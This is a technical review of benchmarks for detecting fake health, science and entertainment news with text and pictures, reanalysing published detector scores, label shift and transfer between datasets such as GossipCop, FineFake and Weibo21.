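*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted 4,874 health posts on X by the error that a helpful Community Note had corrected. Common errors were misdescribing how something works in the body and claiming a cause without good evidence.

Suppose a post includes a chart from a real survey in which 4% of people who took a vitamin had a heart attack over ten years, compared with 6% of those who didn't. The post concludes that the vitamin prevents a third of heart attacks. The numbers are right and the text fits the chart, but people who take vitamins may also smoke less. To catch the error, a detector would have to recognize that a survey like this cannot establish a cause, or find a trial that tested the vitamin.

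An early health dataset, *Med-MMHL*, contains cruder falsehoods. Sun, He and colleagues (2023) took real articles from medical websites such as the Mayo Clinic's and fake ones from fact-checkers' archives. They also made fakes by picking about half of the real articles at random, asking ChatGPT for the "opposite opinion" of some sentences in each, and then having it polish the whole article. However, the opposite of a true sentence is not always false. In one of their examples, a tweet calling the pandemic the worst crisis of our generation became one calling it overhyped, which replaces one opinion with another.

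The table shows the model with the highest accuracy on each task.

| Task | Share of fakes | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Fakes caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles and short claims, text only | 52% | 95.8% | 95.8 | 92.3% |
| Single sentences, some reversed by ChatGPT | 30% | 96.0% | 95.2 | 89.9% |
| Articles and claims, some with pictures, human-written fakes only | 24% | 96.3% | 95.1 | 99.4% |

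Sun and colleagues conclude that whole fake articles are easier to detect than single altered sentences, because an altered sentence contradicts the original only in part. The scores only weakly support this, since macro F1 is 0.6 points lower on sentences but accuracy is slightly higher. The share of fakes hides part of the difference, because always giving the more common label would be right 52% of the time on articles and claims but 70% of the time on sentences. The best model avoided 91% of the errors this strategy would make on articles and claims, and 87% of those it would make on sentences.

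Articles are probably easier because an altered article usually has several reversed sentences, and a detector has to catch only one. ChatGPT also polished the true sentences around them, so a detector could recognise its style without assessing any medical claim. But about half of the items in the first task are short claims, so the task does not isolate the effect of length. A cleaner test would present the same altered sentences both alone and inside their articles.

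These tests used encoders such as BERT and CLIP, not multimodal language models. The detectors could also use the type of picture as an easy clue, since real articles often had decorative photos and fake ones had screenshots. To make this clue less useful, Sun and colleagues added claims from fact-checking sites where the pattern was reversed.

### Multimodal language models on health articles

*From Generation to Detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal language models on MM-Health, which includes 5,791 human-written articles with pictures. These articles and their labels come from four older datasets, including *Med-MMHL*. About four in five of the articles are labelled reliable.

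GPT-4o's published macro F1, without examples, is 0.499 on reliable articles and 0.371 on unreliable ones. This looks worse than guessing, but the scores make sense only if each one covers a single true class. If every article in the calculation is unreliable and the model catches a share r of them, then:

```
F1 on unreliable articles = 2r / (1 + r)
F1 on reliable articles   = 0, because there are none
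macro F1                  = r / (1 + r)
```

On this reading, 0.499 means GPT-4o accepted about 99.6% of reliable articles, and 0.371 means it caught about 59% of unreliable ones. A perfect result would leave only one class in the calculation and score 1.000. That would explain why the results table has many scores near 0.5 and several of exactly 1.000, but none in between. With four reliable articles for every unreliable one, GPT-4o's ordinary macro F1 would be about 0.84 and its accuracy about 91%.

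GPT-4o's main weakness was therefore that it labelled too many unreliable articles as reliable. It caught about 50% of unreliable articles with text alone and somewhat more with pictures. LLaVA-1.6 caught only 9% with pictures, but adding five examples to the prompt raised this to 54%, and it still labelled about 98% of reliable articles correctly. Its low score without examples probably came more from how it applied the labels than from a lack of medical knowledge.

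Some of the apparent misses may not be mistakes. ReCOVery, one of the older datasets, used news outlet ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, so an accurate article from a poorly rated outlet can count as unreliable.

The newer benchmark by Fu and colleagues has 400 health posts with images, but models have to write corrective notes for posts that users have already flagged. A GPT-4.1 judge preferred their system's notes to the human-written ones in 89.6% of cases. The flags give the system a strong hint that something is wrong, whereas a detector has to work that out without them.

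### Science: whether a claim fits the evidence

*M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests mainly for misreported scientific results, rather than for conclusions that don't follow from accurately reported ones. The dataset has 469,264 claims, each with a figure and caption from a scientific paper. PubMed is the source of 15,953 medical claims, and the rest come from preprints in fields such as mathematics, physics, computer science and economics. A language model extracted claims that the papers supported and made some of them false, for example by changing a number, a diagnosis or a body part.

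M2-Verify judges claims against a figure and its caption, which it assumes are correct. If a chart shows a lake warming from 10.2 to 11.0 °C over twenty years, a model can tell from the chart alone that it supports "the lake warmed by 0.8 °C" and contradicts "the lake cooled by 0.8 °C". A social-media post might use the same chart to claim that a nearby factory heated the lake, and checking that would take evidence about other causes. Another post might include an invented chart that matches its text, and a model could do perfectly on M2-Verify and still fail to detect that the chart was invented.

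Ansari and colleagues tested 12 models. The table gives macro F1, without training on the task, for five of them.

| Model | Medical claims | Other scientific claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.0 | 56.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 71.4 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.4 | 68.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.6 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.2 | 59.9 |

These models are small, so their scores are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would do. Qwen scored 72.9 on quantitative finance and 65.0 on high-energy physics, so difficulty varies within science. Training on the dataset raised LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision's score by as much as 28.9 points in mathematics, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the task accounts for some of the low scores.

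The type of alteration mattered more. Qwen detected 85.8% of false medical claims that swapped normal and abnormal findings, but 61.6% of those that moved a finding to a neighbouring body part. It detected 48.2% of reversed comparisons, such as "A is larger than B" changed to "B is larger than A". The last figure corresponds to 27 of 56 claims, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, about 36% to 61%.

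InternVL3 had higher overall accuracy on medical claims than Qwen (76.8% compared with 71.3%) because it accepted more of the true ones. But it caught far fewer false claims, averaging 37.5% across the seven types of alteration, compared with Qwen's 72.5%.

Qwen also relied little on medical figures. Without them, its macro F1 fell by only 2.3 points, from 70.4 to 68.1, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by 16.6. Ansari and colleagues had tried to remove claims that a model could verify from the caption alone, but the remaining text seems to have contained enough clues for Qwen.

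When two experts judged the same claims without seeing the labels, they agreed with each other on 65.4% of medical claims and 79.6% of the others. In a larger check, experts who saw the labels accepted 84.9% of those for medical claims and 79.2% of the rest. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore come from debatable or wrong labels.

### Entertainment: GossipCop and private lives

The best-known entertainment dataset takes its name from Gossip Cop, a website that rated celebrity stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). In *FakeNewsNet*, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) counted stories rated below 5 as fake. Almost 90% of the site's stories scored below 5, so the dataset needed another source of real news. Shu and colleagues used articles from E! Online, an entertainment news site, and counted them all as real because they considered the site trustworthy.

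The fake and real labels therefore rest on different evidence. *Yesterday's News* (2024) lists GossipCop among datasets that mix labels for individual articles with labels for whole publishers. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on the prompted system MRAFnd, describe GossipCop as curated by professional journalists, but that is true only of the fake half.

Gossip Cop did not explicitly link to the stories it rated, so Shu and colleagues had to search for those in the fake half. Its headlines usually denied the rumour, as in "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report", so a program removed words such as "NOT" and searched for the rest. A search like this can find a different article about the same couple instead of the original story.

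The full dataset has 22,140 articles, of which 5,323 (24%) are fake. Among the 18,417 articles with pictures, only 1,650 (9%) are fake. A detector that labelled all the articles with pictures as real would have an accuracy of 91% but a macro F1 of 0.48.

Researchers also select quite different sets of articles. *Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection* (2020) uses 20,350 articles, 23% of them fake. *Robust Misinformation Detection by Visiting Potential Commonsense Conflict* (2025) trains on articles up to 2017 and tests on 2,359 articles from 2018, 25% of them fake. In the first detection tests by Shu and colleagues, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of the test articles were fake. Web pages have also disappeared, and *Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (2021) gives the removal of many items, especially fake ones,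 as one reason its scores are lower than those in earlier work.

Even with perfect labels, gossip can be hard to verify. Suppose a website reports that two actors have secretly married, and shows them leaving an airport together. The photo is genuine and fits the text, but the couple could just as easily have been on holiday. A detector would need a marriage record or a reliable statement from someone who knows, and the couple's representatives might deny a true story to protect their privacy. The report could also be false when published, but if the couple married a month later, a web search would then seem to confirm it.

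Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, found that some models label real gossip as fake more often than other real news. The test used only the text of 1,421 gossip articles and 379 articles on subjects such as politics and crime, all real and all from GossipCop. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the gossip and 7.4% of the other news fake, while GPT-5.2 called 20.9% and 12.1% fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no clear difference between the two groups. Because every article was real, the test does not measure how well the models detect fake news.

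Lai also examined 85 of DeepSeek's and GPT-5.2's false alarms. In 29 cases the model called a claim about someone's private life impossible to verify, in 21 it treated entertainment journalism in general as unreliable, and in 6 it did both. A model that has only the article may be unable to check a private claim, but that doesn't make the claim fake, and Lai's prompt didn't let the model answer that a story was unverifiable.

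DeepSeek was also inconsistent. When Lai retested the 249 real articles that DeepSeek had labelled fake, it labelled 94 of them real, even with the setting that should minimise randomness. Telling DeepSeek to act as an entertainment-news fact-checker corrected about half of the remaining false alarms, but it still detected only 54% of fake entertainment articles, about the same as before. The same instruction did little for GPT-5.2.

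### Why these scores cannot rank the topics

Comparisons within a dataset are the most useful because they can identify a specific weakness while keeping most other conditions the same. M2-Verify shows that a model can detect a swapped diagnosis more easily than a finding in the wrong place. Lai's test shows that some models label real gossip as fake more often than they do other real news.

Differences in scores between datasets reflect more than topic. The best text-only model on *Med-MMHL* has a macro F1 of 95.8, while the best model on M2-Verify's medical claims has 73.0. Both datasets are about health, but the first model was trained on its dataset and judged articles and short claims, while the second had no such training and compared a single claim with a figure. We therefore can't tell from the 23-point gap whether health is an easy or a hard topic.

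The meaning of "fake" also varies between tests. It can mean that a fact-checker rejected a story, that ChatGPT reversed a sentence, or that a claim contradicts a figure. *Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection* also uses a set of health news stories in which any story scoring below 3 counts as fake. Length changes the task too, since an article gives a detector more clues than a sentence, but one false statement can be harder to find among many true ones.

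The share of fakes can change a score even if the detector's skill stays the same. Suppose a detector correctly labels 90% of fake items and 90% of real ones:

| Share of fakes | Accuracy | F1 on fake items | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 24%, as in all of GossipCop | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 9%, as in GossipCop articles with pictures | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Macro F1 falls by 12 points because false alarms about the many real items increasingly outnumber the fakes the detector catches. A fair ranking of topics would need posts of similar length from the same platforms, with the same share of fakes and the same labelling rule.

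## Trained on one source, tested on another

A transfer test evaluates a detector on a topic, platform or dataset that was absent from its training. Transfer scores are usually much lower than scores on familiar sources, but they are a better guide to everyday performance because a detector installed on a new website also has to classify material from a source it wasn't trained on.

Zhou and colleagues gave an early demonstration in FineFake. They used MVAE, a 2019 task-specific network that compresses text and picture into one shared representation. They trained it on a single platform or topic and tested it on others. Both tables give accuracy.

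| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on CNN | Tested on Snopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 0.793 | 0.283 | 0.618 |
| CNN | 0.327 | 0.810 | 0.333 |
| Snopes | 0.628 | 0.280 | 0.657 |

| Trained on | Tested on politics | Tested on entertainment | Tested on conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 0.675 | 0.670 | 0.592 |
| Entertainment | 0.614 | 0.742 | 0.646 |
| Conflict | 0.627 | 0.545 | 0.659 |

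The rows are very probably the training sets, though Zhou and colleagues do not say so. Their larger results table has the test sets across the top, and the CNN row here is consistent with that layout. Nearly all official news in FineFake is real, so a network trained on CNN would tend to label everything real. Labelling every Snopes post real would give an accuracy of 0.327, because 32.7% of them are real, and the table shows 0.333. The main result is the same whichever axis is the training set, because accuracy between Reddit and CNN is about 0.3 in both directions.

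Models trained on one topic and tested on another scored 1 to 20 points lower than models trained on the tested topic. Switching platforms between training and testing lowered scores by 4 to 53 points, and the drop was small only between Reddit and Snopes.

However, MVAE was not a strong detector to begin with. If the test posts have the same mix of real and fake as the full dataset, labeling every post real would give an accuracy of 0.650 on politics, 0.680 on entertainment and 0.570 on conflict. MVAE scores below the matching figure in four of the six tests across topics. Even on Snopes, the platform it was trained on, its accuracy of 0.657 is slightly worse than the 0.673 it would get by labeling every post fake.

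### Covariate shift and label shift

Researchers describe two ways in which a new source can differ from the training source. With x for a post and y for its label, the textbook definitions are:

```
covariate shift:  P(x) changes,  P(y | x) stays the same
label shift:      P(y) changes,  P(x | y) stays the same
```

Covariate shift is a change in what posts look like. Zhou and colleagues give the example of words such as "vaccine", "virus" and "side-effect", which are common in fake health news and rare in business news. A detector that relies on these words has little evidence for judging business posts. Label shift is a change in the share of posts that are fake, such as from 5% on FineFake's official news sites to 67% on Snopes.

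Zhou and colleagues associate covariate shift with topics and label shift, a change in the share of fakes, with platforms. But FineFake's platforms also differ greatly in text length, which averages 813 words on official news sites, 19 on Snopes and 14 on social media. A network trained on Reddit has probably never processed a full news article, so the platform scores alone can't show how much of the drop in performance comes from label shift.

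In a third kind of change, which fits neither definition, a cue means something different in the new source. A picture that has little to do with the text, for example, may be a warning sign in celebrity gossip but normal in a news report with a stock photo. A detector that learned the cue's old meaning will make wrong predictions with high confidence.

### How label shift pushes accuracy below one half

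Suppose sensational wording is the only useful cue, and it appears in 80% of fake posts and 20% of real ones. A detector that follows this cue catches 80% of fakes and clears 80% of real posts. If half of the posts are fake, its macro F1 is 0.80. Now suppose that only 50 of 1,000 posts are fake. The detector catches 40 of them, but it also flags 190 of the 950 real posts:

```
F1 on fake posts = 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 190 + 10)   = 0.286
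F1 on real posts = 2 × 760 / (2 × 760 + 10 + 190) = 0.884
macro F1         = (0.286 + 0.884) / 2            = 0.585
```

Accuracy is still 0.80, because the detector is right about 80% of each class. AUC doesn't change either, since it is based on comparing fake posts with real ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. But more than four out of five posts the detector flags are now real.

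So far the detector's behaviour has stayed the same. In practice a detector also learns how common fakes are in its training set, and this can do far more damage. A well-calibrated detector combines that share with the evidence in the post:

```
odds of fake = odds in training × P(cue | fake) / P(cue | real)
```

For sensational wording, the last part is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. On a platform where 5% of posts are fake, the training odds are 1 to 19, so the cue raises them to only 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. That is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the detector labels every post real. This is sensible on the training platform, where it is right 95% of the time, but on a platform with Snopes's share of fakes it is right only 33% of the time.

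| Fakes in training | Fakes in the test | What the detector does | Accuracy | Macro F1 | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | follows the cue | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 5% | follows the cue | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 5% | calls everything real | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 67% | calls everything real | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

AUC stays at 0.80 even in the last row, because posts with the cue still get a higher score (0.17) than posts without it (0.01). Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 would bring accuracy back to 0.80. A transfer test should therefore report AUC as well as accuracy. Low accuracy with a good AUC points to a badly placed cut-off, which is easy to fix, while a low AUC means the detector's cues don't work in the new source.

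Accuracy is a weighted average of recall on fake posts and recall on real posts, so when it is below one half, at least one of the two recalls must be as well. MVAE, trained on Snopes, had an accuracy of 0.280 on CNN. If 5% of the CNN articles are fake, the same share as across all of FineFake's official sites, MVAE must have labeled between 71% and 76% of the real ones as fake.

The same reasoning doesn't easily explain MVAE's score of 0.327 when trained on CNN and tested on Reddit. About 78% of FineFake's social-media posts are real, so a network that labelled every post real should have done well. Either the Reddit posts in this test were mostly fake, unlike the social-media group as a whole, or MVAE's errors had another cause.

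### Networks that give every post the same label

Zhou and colleagues also ran larger transfer tests on five networks, including their own, KEAN. They report accuracy and weighted F1, and together the two scores can reveal a detector that has stopped discriminating. If a detector gives every post the same label and is right on a share a of them, then

```
weighted F1 = a × 2a / (1 + a)
```

M3FEND, the text-only network by Zhu and colleagues, shows this pattern repeatedly. After training on conflict articles from official news sites, it had an accuracy of 0.334 and a weighted F1 of 0.167 on politics posts from Snopes. A detector with that accuracy would get the same weighted F1 if it gave every post one label, and M3FEND apparently called every post real.

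M3FEND also shows this pattern in a case where it scored well. After training on four topics from official sites, it reached an accuracy of 0.947 on entertainment articles from the same sites, one of the highest transfer scores in the paper. Its weighted F1 of 0.921 again matches the result of giving every article the same label. The high accuracy therefore reflects how few fakes there are on official sites, and doesn't show whether what the model learned carries over to entertainment.

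On politics posts from social media, M3FEND's accuracy was 0.669 after training on official politics articles and 0.331 after training on official conflict articles. The two accuracies add up to 1, and both weighted F1 scores match, to within rounding, those of a model that gives every post the same label. M3FEND therefore seems to have labelled every post real in one test and every post fake in the other.

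All five networks correctly classified 76% to 80% of official politics articles after training on politics posts from social media, so MVAE's 28% on a similar transfer is not inevitable. The opposite kind of transfer, from official news to Snopes, remained hard, and the four earlier networks scored between 0.351 and 0.477.

### Correcting for a different share of fakes

If label shift is the only problem, a developer can correct for it without labelling any new posts. The first step is to estimate the new share of fakes, π, from the detector's own verdicts. A detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of real posts will flag this share of posts:

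```
share flagged = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.6π
```

If the detector flags 23% of the posts on a new platform, the share of fake posts there, π, must be 0.05. The developer then retrains the detector on the old posts, weighting each class by its share on the new platform divided by its share in training. If half of the training posts were fake, fake posts get a weight of 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 and real posts get 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9.

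KEAN uses this method, which depends on fakes on the new platform resembling fakes on the old one. That is doubtful when one platform has 14-word posts and the other has 813-word articles. The method also fails for a detector that labels everything real, because such a detector flags nothing, whatever the true share of fakes is.

Zhou and colleagues report that KEAN does particularly well when the share of fakes changes sharply, as it does from Snopes to official news. But when KEAN was trained on social media and tested on Snopes, its accuracy was 0.634, compared with 0.631 for M3FEND, which does no re-weighting. KEAN also uses background facts from Wikidata and extra training losses, so its scores don't isolate the effect of re-weighting.

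### From Weibo to Weibo21

The two Chinese datasets are an easier test, since both come from Sina Weibo and have similar shares of fakes overall (53% and 49%). Feng and colleagues trained several task-specific networks on the older Weibo dataset and tested them on Weibo21. The table compares the results with those of the same networks trained on Weibo21. FSRU is a network that analyses text and picture features as frequency spectra.

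| Detector | Trained on | Science | Health | Entertainment | All posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EGMD | Weibo21 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| EGMD | Weibo | 74.8% | 77.7% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| DAMMFND | Weibo21 | 94.1% | 88.9% | 95.4% | 91.6% |
| DAMMFND | Weibo | 71.9% | 78.7% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| MMDFND | Weibo21 | 75.0% | 88.8% | 92.0% | 88.7% |
| MMDFND | Weibo | 68.4% | 77.8% | 79.7% | 75.3% |
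| FSRU | Weibo21 | 67.5% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| FSRU | Weibo | 63.3% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 64.5% |

EGMD makes about two and a half times as many errors when tested on the other dataset, even though the platform and language are the same. FSRU's score drops the least, but this doesn't show that it is robust, because it started at only 70.9% on Weibo21. In the same experiments it scored 92.7% when trained and tested on Weibo, which suggests that its training on Weibo21 went badly.

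EGMD and DAMMFND lose more than 20 points on science. The share of fakes can't be the reason, because it is 40% in Weibo's science posts and 39% in Weibo21's. On health, that share drops from 74% to 52%, yet both networks lose less. The loss on science more likely comes from a change in what the posts look like or in how the datasets' creators collected them.

The transfer test is also larger than the familiar-source test. The scores of EGMD, DAMMFND and MMDFND are consistent with a test set of 139 science posts and 573 health posts, about 60% of each topic, whereas the familiar-source scores seem to come from 28 science posts. EGMD's 74.8% accuracy on science corresponds to 104 correct posts out of 139, with a 95% interval of 67% to 81%. This interval lies just below the one for its familiar-source score, so its accuracy on science probably does drop in the transfer test, although the exact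 size of the drop is uncertain. EGMD classified four more science posts correctly than DAMMFND.

When EGMD is trained on Weibo and tested on another source, it improves most on health over a detector that always gives the more common label. It makes 54% fewer errors than that detector on health, 39% fewer on entertainment and 36% fewer on science. Its raw accuracy is highest on entertainment, but that topic also has the most uneven split between real and fake news.

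EGMD's Total, which adds up the gaps in error rates between topics, fell from 0.54 to 0.46. Larger test sets lower the Total anyway, and chance alone would produce about 0.42 here. EGMD therefore seems to get worse by similar amounts across most of the nine topics.

### Language-model detectors on topics they have not seen

Li, Yu and colleagues tested four detectors that, unlike the networks above, have a large language model at their core: RAMM, NRFE, SNIFFER and BLIP-2. They removed one topic from the training posts, then three in a second test, and measured performance on the removed topics. RAMM scored highest in both tests on both Weibo and FineFake. The researchers call the tests zero-shot, but the detectors had trained on labelled posts about the remaining topics, so this differs from prompting a model that has not been trained to detect fake news.

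Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the result to RAMM's use of narratives that recur across topics. This is plausible, because a story about a simple trick that experts want to hide can appear in health, science or finance, and a detector that recognises the story doesn't need to have been trained on the topic. RAMM usually also benefits from retrieving posts on the same topic, but it can't do so here because the training set contains none.

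The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because RAMM also beat the other three detectors on familiar topics. It could finish first again even if it lost as much accuracy as they did. Showing that it generalises better would require comparing how far each detector's accuracy fell from its own score on familiar topics.

The test also leaves out task-specific networks such as DAMMFND, which did better than BLIP-2 and SNIFFER on familiar topics, so it can't show whether a language model helps on new topics. The new topics came from the same dataset as the training posts, so the test didn't include a new platform or labelling method, the changes that reduced MVAE's performance most.

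### Labelling a tenth of the new topic

Labeling a few posts from the new topic may recover part of the loss. *Active Multi-source Domain Adaptation for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents ADOSE, a task-specific network that selects 10% of the new topic's posts for people to label. It has separate classifiers for the text, the picture and the two together, because fake posts deceive in different ways depending on the topic. Chen and colleagues write that fake society posts tend to exaggerate or use fabricated pictures, while fake celebrity news more often pairs text with a picture that doesn't match it.

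ADOSE chooses the posts in two steps, over five rounds. It first adds small random changes to the last layer of each classifier and checks which verdicts flip. A post becomes a candidate if some change flips its verdict but almost no others, which suggests it is close to the boundary between real and fake. ADOSE then selects from the candidates with a diversity score, so that people don't label near-copies.

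Chen and colleagues used the older Weibo dataset and kept only four of its larger topics, leaving out science. They tested on each topic in turn, training on posts from the other three.

| New topic | Accuracy with no labels from it | Accuracy with 10% labelled | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society | 75.7% | 84.2% | 8.4 points |
| Entertainment | 78.4% | 83.7% | 5.3 points |
| Education | 83.5% | 87.2% | 3.7 points |
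| Health | 84.5% | 91.7% | 7.1 points |

The average rises from 80.5% to 86.7%, which is a good gain for little work, since a tenth of the health posts is only about 40 to 56 posts. The gains on the small topics are less certain because they come from so few posts. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 168 health posts and 109 education posts, which would make the improvement 12 posts on health and four on education.

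ADOSE's advantage over simpler ways of choosing posts is smaller. A standard method that labels the posts with the most uncertain predictions matched ADOSE's accuracy on health and averaged 83.9% across the four topics. Chen and colleagues don't compare ADOSE with random selection, which would show how much any selection method adds.

One ablation of ADOSE suggests that the choice of posts to label matters a great deal. Without the first step, which looks for uncertain posts, average accuracy was 80.5%, no better than with no labels from the new topic. The published formula for the second step may explain this. It averages a post's similarity to all the others, and ADOSE picks the posts with the highest values. These would be the most typical posts, the opposite of what the text describes. If the code follows the formula, ADOSE without its first step chose posts that added little useful training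 information. However, the error may be only in the published formula, which could be missing a minus sign.

These results shouldn't be ranked with EGMD's. Feng and colleagues left ADOSE out of their comparison because their own detectors, unlike ADOSE, get no labels from the new dataset.

### Does training on one topic harm another?

Training on posts from other topics can make a detector worse, though most of these methods assume that such posts are useful, or at worst harmless. Lu and colleagues designed DAMMFND to reduce this harm, which is called negative transfer. Lu and Li argue that it can go in only one direction between two topics. In their example, fake society posts rely on sensational language and altered photos, which don't help a detector spot a misreported clinical trial, but knowledge of statistical fallacies from science posts might help it spot a pseudoscientific claim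 in a society post.

Their network, PANDA, therefore chooses which topics to learn from. It first summarises each topic with 16 prototypes, vectors that represent typical posts. It then measures the distance from a source topic s to a target topic t:

```
dist(s → t) = (1/M) × Σ over j of  min over l of ‖ c(s,j) − c(t,l) ‖
```

Here M is the number of prototypes, and c(s,j) is prototype j of topic s. PANDA measures the distance from each source prototype to the nearest target prototype, then averages these distances. The two topics with the shortest average distances to the target become its "neighbours", and an attention step draws on information from those topics only.

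To see why direction matters, suppose that on a line, science has prototypes at 0 and 1, and society has prototypes at 1 and 9.

```
dist(science → society) = (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5
dist(society → science) = (0 + 8) / 2 = 4
```

Both science prototypes have a society prototype nearby, so science counts as a good source for society. But society counts as a poor source for science, because its prototype at 9 is far from both science prototypes.

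The example also shows that the formula partly measures how broad a topic is. Society's other prototype, at 1, coincides with one of science's, and posts of that kind could be very useful for detecting fake science news, but the formula gives society a greater distance because it also contains unrelated material. The formula also doesn't use the labels directly, so two topics with similar posts but different signs of fakery may still be a short distance apart.

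Lu and Li tested what happens when they remove parts of PANDA. The table gives F1.

| Version | Weibo | Weibo21 | FineFake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PANDA | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.803 |
| Same distance in both directions | 0.941 | 0.946 | 0.791 |
| All topics used, with no selection | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.778 |
| Neighbours averaged, with no attention | 0.947 | 0.952 | 0.798 |
| One simple vector for each topic instead of learned prompts | 0.944 | 0.949 | 0.794 |

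Selecting neighbouring topics raises PANDA's score by 2.3 to 2.7 points, and a little under half of that gain disappears if the distance between two topics is the same in both directions. The ablation shows that PANDA's attention step works badly when it draws on every topic. It doesn't show whether society posts themselves do any harm, because every version still trains its shared parts on posts from all topics, and the selection affects only a later step. Lu and Li conclude more broadly that mixing all topics causes negative transfer, but MMDFND and DAMMFND don't select neighbouring topics either, and they score 0.940 and 0.943 on Weibo21, compared with 0.931 for PANDA without selection.

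They tested this directly by training MMDFND without society posts, which changed its F1 on science posts by only 0.007. Changing the verdict on a single science post would move F1 by more, about 0.02. Even if F1 varied by only 0.02 between training runs, reliably detecting a 0.007 difference would take around 65 runs with society posts and 65 without. Those runs would still be tested on only the same 48 or so science posts.

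Differences in topic size also weaken the claim about direction. Removing society posts takes away 29% of Weibo21, while removing science posts takes away less than 3%, so the two experiments would probably have different effects even if the topics were equally useful to each other. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of posts each time.

Lu and Li's other results also cast some doubt on the idea that training on society posts harms detection on science posts. When they added PANDA's modules to MMDFND, training on society posts slightly improved its science score. They see this as evidence that selection turns a harmful source into a useful one. They also credit PANDA with transferring information from large topics, including society, to small ones, including science.

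The results on Weibo_Balanced are also inconclusive. That dataset has fewer society posts and over five times as many science posts, so any harm from the society posts should shrink. But accuracy on science rose for MMDFND, hardly changed for EGMD and fell for DAMMFND.

FineFake offers better evidence that transfer can work better in one direction than the other, because its topics are larger. MVAE scored 0.646 on conflict after training on entertainment, but only 0.545 on entertainment after training on conflict. The first score is 8 points above what it would get by calling every post real, and the second is 13 points below. Label shift may explain part of the difference, since 43% of conflict posts are fake and only 32% of entertainment posts are. Because MVAE trained on one topic at a time, the result shows that one topic can be a poor substitute for another, but not that adding it to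 the training set does harm.

Weibo_Balanced would allow a proper test of the claim about science. An experimenter could divide its 1,282 science posts into five parts and hold out each in turn for testing. Each time, one detector would train on the remaining science posts alone, a second would also get 1,000 posts about society, and a third would get 1,000 about health instead. If training on society posts hurts performance on science, the second detector should do worse than the first on the held-out posts. If only society posts have this effect, the third should do no worse than the first.

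## Experiments that rewrite posts without changing their meaning

Transfer tests usually change topic, length, writing style and the share of fakes together, so a drop in scores can't be traced to any one of them. A rewriting experiment isolates style by changing the wording or picture of a post with a known label, keeping its meaning, and giving both versions to the same detector. The event and the label stay the same, so they can't explain a change in the verdict.

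Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Drifting Away from Truth*, ran such an experiment with the DRIFTBENCH dataset. They took 4,000 text-image pairs from NewsCLIPpings, an older collection of news photos and captions. Half are real pairs, in which the photo has its own caption, and half are out-of-context pairs. They then used generative models to produce six altered sets, for a total of 16,000 items, or 2,000 for each row of this table.

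| Label | Picture | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | original | original |
| Real | redrawn | original |
| Real | original | reworded |
| Real | redrawn | reworded |
| Fake | original, from another story | original |
| Fake | redrawn, from another story | original |
| Fake | original | invented |
| Fake | invented | invented |

GPT-4o reworded the captions. For example, it changed "fight to contain" to "work to control" in a caption about volunteers at a bushfire. FLUX.1 Redux, an image model, redrew the photos as new pictures of the same kind of scene. The last two rows do change the meaning, because GPT-4o altered the event to make the caption false. For the last row, another FLUX model also drew a picture to match the false caption. The items in these two rows are new fakes, so they don't belong in a test of style.

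Three graduate students checked 160 of the items whose meaning was supposed to stay the same, 40 of each type. They judged that 98.6% of the altered real items and 96.6% of the redrawn fake ones conveyed the same meaning as the original. This supports the labels, but the question was general enough to miss some relevant changes. If a caption names a politician and the redrawn face no longer looks like that politician, the picture may still pass the check because it shows "a politician giving a speech", but a detector that recognises faces could justifiably flag the mismatch.

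### Redrawn pictures and false alarms

The table compares results on the original picture-text pairs with results on the same pairs after only the picture was redrawn. Li, Wu and colleagues used the first three models with prompting alone. The other three are systems built for the task. CMIE looks for deeper links between picture and text and filters web evidence, SNIFFER is a model fine-tuned on out-of-context pairs, and LEMMA writes its own search queries.

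| Detector | Accuracy | Real posts correct | Fakes caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% → 64.4% | 75.6% → 35.7% | 91.1% → 93.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% → 72.4% | 89.2% → 53.5% | 87.5% → 91.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 73.7% → 63.7% | 91.1% → 62.7% | 56.3% → 64.7% |
| CMIE | 90.9% → 72.4% | 93.6% → 72.8% | 88.2% → 72.1% |
| SNIFFER | 84.3% → 73.5% | 93.2% → 76.0% | 76.2% → 71.1% |
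| LEMMA | 79.6% → 68.9% | 92.8% → 83.1% | 66.5% → 54.7% |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude lost accuracy only on real posts. With 2,000 posts in each class, GPT-4o-mini got about 800 fewer real posts right and about 40 more fake posts right. Claude got about 710 fewer real posts right and about 80 more fake posts right.

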